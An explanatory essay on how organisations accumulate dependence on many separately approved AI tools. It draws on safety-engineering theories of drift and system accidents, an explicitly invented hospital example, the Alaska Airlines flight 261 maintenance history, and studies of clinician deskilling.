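# How slow accumulation of AI dependence produces failures no single deployment causes

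## Why approving each AI system separately can miss the combined risk

Organisations mostly adopt artificial intelligence (AI) one system at a time. A hospital might buy a program that writes up consultations, then one that warns of infection, then one that plans staffing, and someone approves each purchase on its own merits. Staff come to rely on all of these systems, which together can fail in a way that none of them would alone. Safety researchers studied this pattern in ferries, chemical plants and aircraft long before AI reached most workplaces. They developed theories of how reasonable decisions add up to an accident, and methods for finding the danger beforehand. How well these apply to AI is a newer and less settled question.

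A deployment is one AI system in use for one purpose, so an infection alarm and a staffing program are two deployments even if the same company sells both. An accident is an outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death, a wrecked machine or a leak of private records. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) calls this a loss and defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. For example, a release of toxic gas from a chemical plant is a hazard whichever way the wind blows, and it leads to an accident if the wind carries the gas to a town.

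A sociotechnical system is the arrangement of people, equipment, rules and institutions on which safe work depends. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) described it as a series of levels, from legislators through regulators, managers and work planners to the operators of a hazardous process. He argued that nobody can understand the safety of the whole system by studying each level separately and adding up the results.

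### How approval usually works

AI systems tend to be approved one at a time, each with its own risk assessment and sign-off. For *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) read 74 official documents relevant to AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Under NHS England's guidance, a hospital that wants a scribe appoints a Clinical Safety Officer, identifies the main risks, writes a safety case and a hazard log, assesses data protection, confirms that the supplier has met its own safety standard, and sets up monitoring. NHS Scotland wants two safety assessments, one from the manufacturer and one from the organisation that will use the product.

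Some hospitals use a lighter approval process. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes how one hospital approved a generative AI tool. An ethics committee classified the project, the medical leadership authorised it collectively, and the developers demonstrated the tool in a one-hour review session before launch.

There are good reasons to approve AI systems separately. A vendor can supply evidence only about its own product, and the law often applies to individual products too. For instance, NHS England considers an AI scribe unlikely to be a medical device if it only transcribes speech, but likely to be one if it summarises. A careful review of a single product will also catch a tool that is bad in itself.

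Some guidance goes beyond reviewing each product separately. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, recommends that each institution set up a governance committee to review AI systems. A committee that sees every tool could in principle assess their combined risk. September 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and CHAI, a health AI coalition, is meant to reduce errors "for individual products and broadly across the system". To reduce errors across the system, a hospital would need some way of assessing its tools together.

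### Looking for the part that failed

Safety engineers' older methods do not readily supply one. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each component can fail and trace each failure forward to its effect on the whole system. In a fault tree, they start from an undesired event, such as a main engine failure, and work backward through the combinations of faults that could cause it, joining them with AND and OR. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) describes both approaches as "failure-based".

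Approving each system separately assumes that accidents happen as chains of events. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, and the tank bursts at operating pressure. If accidents happen this way, it makes sense to look for an event that can be prevented, or blocked from leading to the next. It also makes sense to study the components separately and combine the results, provided that the components work independently and behave the same alone as they do together. There must also be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and analysts must be able to examine the remaining interactions two at a time. Leveson and Thomas accept that the electromechanical machinery of the past met these conditions closely enough.

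Their handbook describes a small case where the conditions did not hold. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on the state's ferries move with their engines off, so the devices worked as their makers intended and disabled the rental cars. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

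The 2014 explosion at the Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, was a much more serious example. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes how an automatic protection system closed to keep liquid out of the flare, which carried off exhaust gas. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. The fault was in the design, since the protective devices worked as intended.

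Leveson promotes a rival method, and she concedes that very few scientific comparisons exist between it and HAZOP, one of the established techniques. Her criticism also understates the scope of the NASA manual, which does not limit fault trees to broken parts. Stamatelatos and colleagues allow human errors, software errors and "any other pertinent events" into a fault tree, and their foreword warns that several frequent and nearly harmless events can combine into a disaster.

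A narrower criticism of fault trees still holds, which is that the analyst has to name the undesired event at the outset and then includes only the faults that seem realistic. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), a study of the use of AI coding agents inside a generic AI company, set fault trees aside partly because the method assumes a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

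### An invented hospital with six AI tools

The hospital in this example and its figures are invented. Over three years it adopts six AI tools, for note-taking, message triage, sepsis alerts (sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection), image pre-reading, discharge summaries and staffing. This mix is realistic enough, as *From Algorithm to Bedside* opens with a hospital scene in which a sepsis alert pages a nurse, an AI scribe drafts clinic notes and a triage tool reorders the radiology worklist.

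All six tools make occasional mistakes, so clinicians check their output. Checking each tool takes a clinician 12 minutes per shift, and each clinician has 45 spare minutes. At every review, the assessors compare the 12 minutes for one tool with the full 45 and approve it, even though checking all six takes 72 minutes.

| Tools in use | Checking needed (minutes) | Spare time (minutes) | Checking that does not fit |
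|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 45 | none |
| 2 | 24 | 45 | none |
| 3 | 36 | 45 | none |
| 4 | 48 | 45 | 3 minutes (6.25%) |
| 5 | 60 | 45 | 15 minutes (25%) |
| 6 | 72 | 45 | 27 minutes (37.5%) |

With all six tools in place, clinicians rush or skip 27 of the 72 minutes of checking. If they spread the shortage evenly, each tool gets 7.5 of the 12 minutes it needs. No tool has malfunctioned. The assessors tested whether the checking time for one tool, *c*, fit within the spare time, *S* (*c* ≤ *S*). But the hospital's safety depended on whether the checking time for all *n* tools fit (*n* × *c* ≤ *S*), and it no longer did once the hospital added the fourth tool.

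Reviewing the six tools in pairs or trios would have missed the problem too. Each of the fifteen possible pairs needs 24 minutes and each of the twenty possible trios needs 36, both of which fit within the time the clinician has. The tools are connected only by their use of the same clinician's working day; they exchange no data and do not interfere with one another technically.

A fault tree would have a related problem. Suppose the hospital had drawn one for the note-taking tool in its first year, with harm to a patient at the top and two events below it joined by AND: the note contains a serious error, and the clinician fails to notice. The analyst would have estimated the chance of the second event when the clinician had 45 minutes for a 12-minute job. Five more tools would then raise that chance a good deal, but the diagram would stay the same. Rasmussen described the same problem with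 work instructions. Designers often write each instruction for a single task in isolation, while the people who follow it have several tasks competing for their time, and departing from the rules can be quite rational given that workload.

The hospital should have kept a running total, which would have been easy with these numbers, but real hospitals often lack them. Atiku found that guidance written for scribes treats the clinician's check as the central safeguard, yet few of those documents state how long a careful check should take or how a clinic should protect the time. (Only 13 of the 74 documents are about scribes, and Atiku selected and coded the set alone, so the finding is one researcher's reading of that set rather than a complete survey.) Carlucci and colleagues noticed a similar gap in what AI companies publish about their own controls, which describe code review of individual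 changes but don't clearly make anyone responsible for monitoring the combined effect.

A more serious objection is that the example ignores the time AI tools save. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) reviewed 21 studies in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* and found that AI note-taking was associated with lower workload. Eight studies reported savings of 0.9 to 3 minutes of documentation time per appointment. At those rates, a clinician would recover the missing 27 minutes in 9 to 30 appointments. In a busy clinic, the shortage might disappear if managers left the saved time free.

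The evidence for this is limited. It comes mostly from volunteers who adopted the tools early, and when Gong and colleagues pooled the two studies of documentation time that they could combine, the result was compatible with no saving. Tools for imaging and alerts had mixed effects, and in one study a sepsis alert raised the workload score by 14 points. None of the 21 studies used a validated instrument to measure the burden of checking AI output, which is the quantity that matters most here. A hospital would therefore have to measure whether its own collection of tools saves more time than it takes up. The example shows only that the combined effect can be harmful even when each separate review is correct.

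### What "no single cause" means

Suppose a discharge summary in this hospital omits a dose change, a hurried clinician signs it, and the patient is harmed. The claim that no single deployment caused the accident could mean that no deployment was faulty. Each tool performed within the limits on which the hospital approved it, and the omission was one of the occasional errors that everyone expected. The claim could also mean that no deployment was enough to cause the accident by itself. If the discharge tool had been the only one in the building, the clinician would have had ample time to check the summary and would probably have caught the omission. Or it could mean that no deployment made any difference, so the patient would still have been harmed if the hospital had removed any one of the six.

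Each tool made a difference in this example. If the hospital removes any one of them, the checking falls to 60 minutes, and the part clinicians have no time for falls from 27 minutes to 15. They still run short of time, but they miss less. The discharge tool also mattered to this patient because it produced the summary. The argument about accumulated risk requires only that no deployment was faulty and that none was enough to cause the failure alone.

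A tool can contribute to the combined risk without being defective. A vendor who misses this may conclude from a tool's clean record that it contributed nothing, and a critic may take proof that it contributed as proof of a defect. It is also a mistake to blame the fourth tool because the total passed 45 minutes when it arrived, since any of the six would have had the same effect in that position.

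People can still have done something wrong even when no deployment was faulty. An investigator could fairly criticize the hospital's poor review procedure, but is more likely to blame the clinician. Rasmussen observed that after an accident it is easy to find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice. Atiku's documents also end up making the clinician's responsibility for the final note clearer than the clinician's means of checking it.

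To do better, a hospital would have to decide how to model such risks, how to detect them and who is responsible for them. A useful model has to represent what the tools share, in this case the clinician's time, and how that changes as tools are added. Two starting points are Rasmussen's account of work drifting toward a safety boundary and STPA, the hazard analysis method that Leveson and Thomas teach. The risks are hard to detect because most skipped checks do no harm, and a log of malfunctions would stay empty. Someone signed off on each of the six tools, but nobody was responsible for the 45 minutes of clinician time they shared.

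## Drift: how reasonable decisions move an organisation toward an accident

Drift into failure is an organisation's gradual movement toward an accident through decisions that each looked reasonable at the time. The invented hospital ran short of checking time because it kept adding tools while the working day stayed the same length. In most workplaces, the way people do their jobs also changes, and it tends to change in one direction. Rasmussen modelled this in 1997, and much of the later writing on drift builds on that model.

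### Rasmussen's model

Rasmussen pictured all the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. An organisation that crosses the first spends so much that it goes out of business. If it crosses the second, the workload is more than the staff will accept. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, or safety boundary, beyond which normal work can turn into an accident. People have a good deal of freedom within these boundaries, because no set of instructions settles every detail of a job.

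Two pressures affect how they use that freedom. Managers push for efficiency, which reduces the risk of economic failure, and workers look for ways to save effort, which helps keep their workload acceptable. A change that brings the work closer to the limit of safe operation often improves efficiency and saves effort.

The steps are small local experiments in which people adjust their methods to suit conditions that vary from day to day. Rasmussen compared these adjustments to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Without any pressure they would have no overall direction, but people keep the ones that save effort and managers encourage the ones that save money, so the work gradually shifts towards less effort and lower cost. In the hospital, a clinician short of time might start skimming the discharge summaries of patients who stayed only one night. If nothing bad happens,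 colleagues may copy the habit, and a few months later someone may try it with two-night stays.

People rarely know how close they are to an accident. *Transgressing the boundaries*, a commentary on Rasmussen's diagram, points out that the diagram has two safety lines, one for the real boundary and one for where people believe it is. The distance between current practice and the real boundary is the safety margin, and it can shrink without visible signs. Hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence, so a lapse in one has no immediate effect and nobody notices it. How far one person can safely go also depends on which defences other people have already weakened. A clinician who skims a summary does little harm while a pharmacist checks every dose, but the pharmacist may also have cut back on checks, trusting the clinician to read the summary.

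Eventually some ordinary variation sets off the accident. Rasmussen thought that if an extra safety measure had blocked that trigger, another would very likely have caused an accident later. He also doubted that wider margins would last, since people adapt and use up the extra room. Safety campaigns counter this drift, but only while someone keeps them going. He put more hope in showing people where the boundary is and letting them practise working near it.

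Rasmussen's model has no equations, though later researchers have built simulations of drift. He did not estimate how fast an organisation migrates, and his evidence came mainly from accidents.

### The Zeebrugge ferry

One of these was the loss of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized in 1987 just after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Rasmussen drew a diagram of the decisions behind it. Some affected the ship's stability: the shipyard had added equipment, truck companies' routines led to excess loads, and the ship carried too many passengers. Others affected how the crew docked and departed. These included the design of the berths at Calais and Zeebrugge, the ship's transfer to the Zeebrugge route, time pressure from operations managers, and the crew's working patterns.

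Whether the ship could safely be transferred to Zeebrugge depended on the berth there, the loads that trucks were bringing aboard, and the habits of a crew in a hurry. Different people controlled each of these, in different departments and companies and at different times. An investigator who starts from the capsizing can trace the combination quite easily. The managers had to anticipate it from their own part of the business, and Rasmussen notes beside the diagram that they "very likely will not see the wood for the trees".

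Jens Rasmussen read the court reports on Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl as evidence that cost pressure had systematically moved each organisation toward an accident, rather than that independent failures had happened to coincide.

### Vaughan, Snook and Dekker

Three related ideas cover parts of this ground and are easy to confuse.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealing the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets had eroded on earlier flights. Vaughan found that technical experts had for years defined the risk away by treating such anomalies as normal. She called this the normalization of deviance, a term others have since applied to AI companies. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes it as a gradual process that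 poor communication between the layers of NASA's administration made worse. Vaughan saw the same pattern in the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. Foam loss was familiar by then, and may have occurred on every mission, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003), a chapter that Vaughan largely wrote.

Practical drift is Scott Snook's term for the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. It comes from his book *Friendly Fire* (2000), about two American fighter jets that shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. Units that mostly work apart adapt the rules to their own tasks, and little goes wrong until they have to work closely together and each assumes that the others still follow the original rules.

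In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker applied his term "drift into failure" to whole industries, including their regulators. He argued that accidents grow out of normal people doing normal work, and that organisations, which must reconcile staying safe with staying in business, move toward disaster in small steps. He explained that they don't correct themselves because managers can easily measure the time and money a shortcut saves, but not the safety it uses up. If an aircraft lands safely after a shortcut, the decision appears to have been safe, and the new practice becomes the starting point for the next step.

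The three ideas differ in what changes. Vaughan describes a change in what a warning sign means to engineers, who worry about it less even though it may look the same on every flight. Snook describes a change in practice while the written procedures stay the same. Dekker recognises that the procedures can change too. An auditor can find practical drift by comparing the work with the written procedures, but will pass an organisation whose procedures have drifted along with its practice.

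### Alaska Airlines flight 261

In Dekker's main example, a plane crash, the written rules did change. On January 31, 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-83 went out of control and fell into the Pacific off California. All 88 people aboard died, according to *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, an account by the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator.

The horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, tilts to raise or lower the aircraft's nose. On the MD-83, a motor tilts it by turning a long screw, the jackscrew, inside a nut. The nut is made of softer metal so that it wears first, and it needs regular grease. On flight 261, about 90% of the thickness of the nut's threads had worn away before the rest sheared off.

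Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) checked the airline's records for how often mechanics were supposed to grease the mechanism. The dates and intervals below come from the NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003). A and B checks are routine inspections.

| Date | When lubrication was due | Flight hours | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
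| March 1985 | every second B check | 700 | |
| March 1987 | every B check | 500 | −29% |
| July 1988 | every eighth A check | 1,000 | +100% |
| February 1991 | every eighth A check | 1,200 | +20% |
| December 1994 | every eighth A check | 1,600 | +33% |
| July 1996 | every 8 months | about 2,550 | +59% |

In 1991 and 1994 the airline kept the same instruction for the jackscrew but spaced its A checks further apart, which lengthened the interval between jackscrew tasks. In 1996 it moved the task to an eight-month calendar schedule with no limit on flight hours, although the nut wears with use and the airline could fly its aircraft more in that time.

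The airline justified this last extension by the manufacturer's new recommendation of 3,600 hours or 15 months, which was well above the airline's 2,550 hours. But the manufacturer had originally recommended 300 to 350 hours, in 1964. The group that arrived at 3,600 had extended a whole package of checks without analysing each task, and the design engineers did not know about the change. The NTSB could not establish what justification, if any, the airline had offered for the extensions of 1988, 1991 and 1994.

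Over the same period the airline extended the interval between end play checks, which measure the gap between screw and nut to show how far the nut has worn. Dekker reports that the interval grew from 5,000 flight hours in 1985 to 6,400 in 1988 and about 9,550 in 1996. The manufacturer recommended no more than 7,200. When the aircraft crashed, it had flown almost 9,000 hours since its last check.

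Each extension made the other more dangerous. With lubrication every 500 hours, missing one session leaves the nut without fresh grease for 1,000 hours. With lubrication every 2,550 hours, it leaves the nut without fresh grease for 5,100. Frequent end play checks would have given the airline a chance to catch the resulting wear. Someone reviewing only one of the two schedules could have assumed that the other was adequate, either because inspections would reveal any problem or because the nut was getting its grease.

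The last end play check, in September 1997, shows how reasonable an individual decision could look. A mechanic and an inspector measured the gap at 0.040 inches, the permitted maximum, and the inspector planned a replacement. Three days later the lead mechanic on another shift crossed out the replacement, which he thought unnecessary at 0.040, and ordered a new measurement. His colleagues measured the gap five times and got 0.033 each time. The rules allowed the part to stay in service at either reading. The NTSB later found that this on-aircraft method of measuring was very unreliable.

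There are also signs of Snook's kind of drift. The mechanic responsible for the last lubrication thought the job took about an hour, but Boeing, which had taken over the manufacturer, estimated about four and a half hours. Investigators found no effective grease where the screw met the nut.

Dekker's account simplifies the record in two places. He says the lubrication interval rose to 1,000 hours in 1987, when according to the NTSB it had just fallen to 500. This makes an uneven history look like a steady increase. He also writes that nobody violated any rules in making the extensions. That may be true of the extensions themselves, but the NTSB found "widespread systemic deficiencies" in the airline's maintenance. For instance, the airline had switched to a different grease without the required signatures, and it tested for wear with a home-made tool that did not meet the manufacturer's specifications.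 Neither practice is easy to describe as normal work in a normal organisation, although the NTSB did not find that either caused the crash.

### What drift is not

AI engineers use "model drift" to mean something else, the loss of accuracy that occurs when the data a model receives come to differ from its training data. A hospital's sepsis alert can lose accuracy this way while the staff check it as carefully as ever. The staff can also gradually stop checking an alert that remains as accurate as on the day it was approved. A hospital that monitors only the model's accuracy would miss this change in the staff's behaviour.

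Wear is a physical process. The threads on flight 261 wore down, but what drifted was the airline's schedule for greasing and measuring them.

People are reckless when they recognise a danger and go ahead anyway, whereas in drift they mostly believe that what they are doing is safe enough. *Adverse Moral Selection*, a 2026 paper on the clinical workforce, cites earlier work on years-long departures from standards in health care, which were rarely malicious and typically happened under pressure to perform. The difference between drift and recklessness depends on what people knew, which an investigator may not be able to establish.

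In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so complex and tightly coupled that several small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody expected. Such an accident could happen on the first day of operation, whereas drift takes time. Downer proposed a further category, the epistemic accident, in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), after studying the 1988 failure of an Aloha Airlines fuselage. He questioned the assumption that every technological failure comes from an error that someone could in principle have foreseen. If he is right, some accidents that look like the result of a long drift owe more to gaps in engineers' knowledge.

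### Objections

Once an accident has happened, it is easy to pick out the steps that led to it. Alaska Airlines changed the timing of whole packages of maintenance tasks during those years, and the jackscrew's history stands out because the jackscrew failed. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, a paper on drift in health care, calls it "a seemingly universal truth" that early warning signals turn up in the aftermath of major accidents. Dekker (2002) had already proposed a method for avoiding hindsight, in which investigators reconstruct how people's actions made sense to them at the time. This makes for a fairer judgement of the people, but it doesn't settle which of the many changes belong in an account of the accident. The airline's own records are a better defence against hindsight in this case, because they were written before the crash and date every extension. They show that the changes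 happened, though hindsight may still exaggerate their importance.

The way researchers choose their cases is a bigger problem. Rasmussen's four examples all ended in disaster, as did Challenger and flight 261. To know how dangerous drift is, researchers would need to know how many organisations drifted just as far and had no accident.

The jackscrew maintenance on Flight 261's aircraft can be roughly compared with that at other airlines and on the rest of Alaska's fleet. The FAA describes changing maintenance intervals as normal practice in the industry. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) reported that lubrication intervals varied widely, with some as short as 500 hours, though Alaska's was long. Among Alaska's 34 MD-80 series aircraft, the NTSB found excessive wear on three. It inferred from the rest that lubrication every eight months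 was enough when mechanics did it properly. The longer interval therefore did not wreck the jackscrew by itself, but it left less margin for poorly done lubrication.

Dekker can fairly reply that he would expect this, since an organisation can use up its safety margin for years without an accident. But the size of the added risk is still unknown, and more case studies of disasters will not reveal it. *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022) is harsher about the "New View" of safety, the wider school to which Dekker belongs. It finds no published, peer-reviewed evidence on whether any of the school's propositions are valid. This criticism covers the school's whole programme for improving safety, of which drift is only one part.

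Critics can also object that nothing could refute the theory. If a drifting organisation has an accident, the explanation is that it crossed the boundary, and if it has none, that it has not reached the boundary yet. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* finds the same difficulty in Perrow's theory, since years without an accident never rule out a future one, and an analyst can draw the limits of the system so that a normal accident did or did not occur. An analyst of drift can similarly choose the starting point. Alaska's final lubrication interval was 8.5 times the 300 hours of 1964, 3.6 times the 1985 interval, and within the manufacturer's 1996 recommendation.

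I think this objection holds against the theory as a general claim about organisations, but it is weaker against a specific claim about one organisation. In a single case, an investigator can name the starting point, say what is moving, and look for independent evidence of where the boundary lies.

The word "drift" may also excuse people who knew better, because it suggests that nobody was in control. *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) calls it "a mystifying construct" that disregards, among other things, principles of engineering design. Flight 261 lends some support to the criticism about design. The MD-83 had no fail-safe mechanism to prevent disaster if the nut lost its threads, and a design with one could have tolerated a good deal of drift.

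Some people did know that oversight was failing. In November 1999, less than three months before the crash, a supervisor in the FAA's Seattle office wrote to his superiors that staffing had "reached a critical point". The inspector responsible for Alaska Airlines later testified that "nobody was out there looking at the carrier". The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) quotes the NTSB's acting chairwoman, Carol Carmody, as saying the FAA had "failed miserably".

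Defenders of the theory answer that explaining a decision does not excuse it. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, offers a way to do one without the other, although he wrote as a critic of Dekker. He argues that people can prevent accidents without predicting them, by finding the conditions without which an accident would not have happened and concentrating on those that someone had the power to change. However gradual the drift was, the FAA could have refused the extensions and the airline could have kept a limit on flight hours.

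### What would count against a claim of drift

A claim of drift is weak if the record shows no consistent direction. Alaska cut its lubrication interval once and then increased it four times, which fits drift. The size of the steps fits less well, because Dekker's theory describes small increments and the interval doubled in 1988. If an organisation abandons its old standard in one step, the explanation should be a bad decision, and investigators should look at who made it. A memo showing that the person who approved a change expected it to cause harm would also point away from drift, towards recklessness.

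Practice can also change a great deal without reducing the safety margin. If measurements from the whole fleet had shown that the nuts wore no faster as the intervals grew, and that a missed lubrication did no more damage than before, the longer intervals would have made the airline more efficient without making it less safe. This is hard to check because airlines did not have to record end play measurements that fell within the limits.

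Finally, the same accident might have happened under the old rules. In 1984, when the manufacturer recommended lubrication every 600 hours, it reported that three jackscrew assemblies had worn out in under 6,000 hours and blamed inadequate lubrication. Poor lubrication could evidently ruin a nut even on a short schedule, so the case for drift on flight 261 rests on the NTSB's judgement that the longer schedule made such damage more likely.

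Before the second tool arrives, the hospital could make its claim easier to test by recording how long clinicians spend checking the first one and what share of planted errors they catch, then repeating both measurements each year. If the checking time falls and the catch rate stays the same, the staff have become quicker at the job. If both fall, the hospital has evidence of drift before any patient has come to harm.

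## Dependence: when an organisation can no longer work without its AI systems

An organisation depends on an AI system when it can no longer do a task to the required standard and volume without it. It can test this by removing the system for a week and checking whether staff still meet both. The invented hospital could switch off its note-taking tool for a week, then count how many patients the clinicians saw and how many of the notes were fit to use.

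Clinicians fail the test if either the standard or the volume of their work drops, for example if they write careless notes or see only half their patients. A week-long trial suits most offices and clinics. For a day, people can work late or put things off, which hides the problem, and over a year the organisation could hire and train enough people to work without the system. An hour would be a better test for a system that keeps an aircraft stable. Staff should be free to use whatever they would have in a real outage, including a rival AI product. If they can do their work for the week with the rival product, the organisation does not depend on that particular system, though it may depend on having one of that kind.

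Drift moves an organisation toward the safety boundary, and dependence makes it expensive to move back.

### Use, trust and lock-in

Heavy use is a poor guide to dependence. A clinic could run a spelling checker thousands of times a day and hardly miss it if it were removed, while a factory may be unable to plan production without a scheduling program it runs four times a year. Dependence also differs from trust, which is a belief about whether the output is right. Clinicians can distrust a tool, complain about it every week and still be unable to keep up with their work without it.

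Contractual lock-in makes it hard to leave a supplier, which is different from depending on the supplier's product. A hospital can be bound for five years to a product that nobody uses, or depend heavily on one that it could cancel tomorrow. Lock-in and dependence also have different remedies. After the US government forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, the consultancy Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* advised companies to design their software so that they could swap one model for another. This makes it easier to change suppliers, but it doesn't make staff any better at doing the work themselves.

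### Four routes into dependence

Suppose one clinic in the invented hospital has ten clinicians, who each see patients for 30 hours a week. An appointment takes 18 minutes if the clinician writes the note by hand and 15 with the AI scribe, a saving at the top of the range Gong and colleagues reported. The clinic books 1,000 appointments a week, the most its clinicians can manage when writing notes by hand, so it does not depend on the scribe when it is introduced.

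Then, after a year of correcting drafts, the clinicians write notes from scratch more slowly, and an appointment without the scribe takes them 20 minutes. Next, one clinician retires. The clinic leaves the post empty because the remaining nine can cover 1,000 appointments a week with the scribe. It also throws out the old note templates. The waiting list is long and the nine clinicians can see 1,080 patients a week, so the clinic soon books that many. Finally, the hospital connects its billing and referral programs to the scribe's output, so a clinician who writes a note by hand must spend another five minutes typing the same details into those programs.

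| Stage | Appointments booked per week | Possible without the scribe | Shortfall | Handwritten practice that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe arrives | 1,000 | 1,000 | none | 1,000 |
| Skills fade | 1,000 | 900 | 100 (10%) | 600 |
| One clinician fewer | 1,000 | 810 | 190 (19%) | 240 |
| Workload grows | 1,080 | 810 | 270 (25%) | none |
| Other programs need the output | 1,080 | 648 | 432 (40%) | none |

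The last column gives the number of appointments that clinicians could do by hand each week, to stay in practice, without cancelling anyone. When skills have faded but all ten clinicians are still there, the scribe leaves them 3,000 spare minutes a week. A handwritten appointment takes five extra minutes, so they have time for 600. The retirement cuts this to 240, and the extra bookings cut it to zero. At first, the clinicians could have regained their skills without cancelling appointments, but the later decisions used up the time they needed to practise.

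The number of extra clinicians the clinic would need to work by hand rises in the same way. It would have needed about one more after the first step, and would need six more after the fourth, on top of the nine it has.

Few managers would keep spare capacity they might never use if it meant paying for an idle clinician or leaving patients waiting. Someone who reviewed the clinic after each step would also find it running well, because the shortfall appears only when the scribe is off. The steps can come in another order, and an organisation may take only one or two of them.

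*AI System Claude Fable 5 Leads to Mass Developer Layoffs* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, reports an unverified claim from a viral Reddit post. The post says a mid-sized software company laid off over 90% of its developers, keeping eight, because Anthropic's model could do most of their work. If the claim is true, the team once had more than 80 people, and the remaining eight, however skilled, could hardly do its work without the model for a week.

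### Bainbridge and the operator who takes over

The argument about fading skill is much older than today's AI. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers of automatic plants tended to see the human operator as the unreliable part, so they automated whatever they could. They left the operator the jobs they did not know how to automate, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it failed.

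People do both jobs badly. They cannot concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens, and they lose manual skills that they do not use. Yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation. They also need time to understand what the plant is doing, which they do not have in an emergency. Bainbridge noted that operators would come to the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process.

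Bainbridge saw that the first operators of an automated plant would hide the problem because they had learned the work by hand, which their successors would never have done. A newly qualified doctor who has always used an AI scribe would be in the same position as those successors. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation, which seldom needs a human to step in, may need the greatest spending on operator training.

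In her paper, she argues from experience and earlier psychology and does not measure how fast skill declines. She was also writing about operators who controlled a plant from minute to minute, whose work differs from that of a doctor reading an AI-written note.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

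*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after, when doctors were using the tool for some patients but not others. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period.

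If the AI caused this, the doctors could still do the examinations, but they were missing about a fifth of the cases where they would once have found something. These centres would have failed the withdrawal test on the quality of their work, rather than on its volume like the clinic in the invented example. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, said the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on the tool.

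The design cannot show that the AI was responsible because, as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out, a before-and-after comparison does not separate the AI from whatever else changed in those months. The number of examinations, for example, rose from 795 to 1,382 (including 734 that doctors did with AI) in periods of the same length. Busier doctors may look less carefully, or the extra patients may have been healthier in ways that age and sex do not capture.

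The results of the examinations with AI also make it harder to conclude that doctors simply lost skill. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these examinations, which is below their rate before the tool was introduced. Perhaps their skill fell and the tool made up for only part of the loss, or adenomas may have been harder for anyone to find in the later patients. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign the tool to some doctors and not others, then remove it and compare the two groups.

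Not all specialists expect the same result. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings a "reassuring signal". The Polish result justifies monitoring doctors' unassisted detection rates, but it is too weak to support a general estimate of how much AI use reduces skill.

### Experiments on skill

Experiments can avoid some of these problems by assigning AI help at random, but they use short tasks and volunteers with little at stake. In the second experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 308 people practised mathematics problems with an AI assistant and 277 practised without one. The assistant improved scores during practice. After it was removed, the people who had used it solved an average of 71% of the last three problems, a smaller share than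 the control group. They also skipped more problems, although that difference was not statistically significant overall.

Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. The researchers varied the cost of asking, and people asked more often when it was lower. Those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. Because participants chose whether to ask, the askers may have differed from the rest to begin with, though the researchers used a statistical model to separate initial ability from later change. People's scores with AI also overpredicted their scores without it. A manager who uses daily results to judge how well staff would cope in an outage is likely to overestimate them in the same way.

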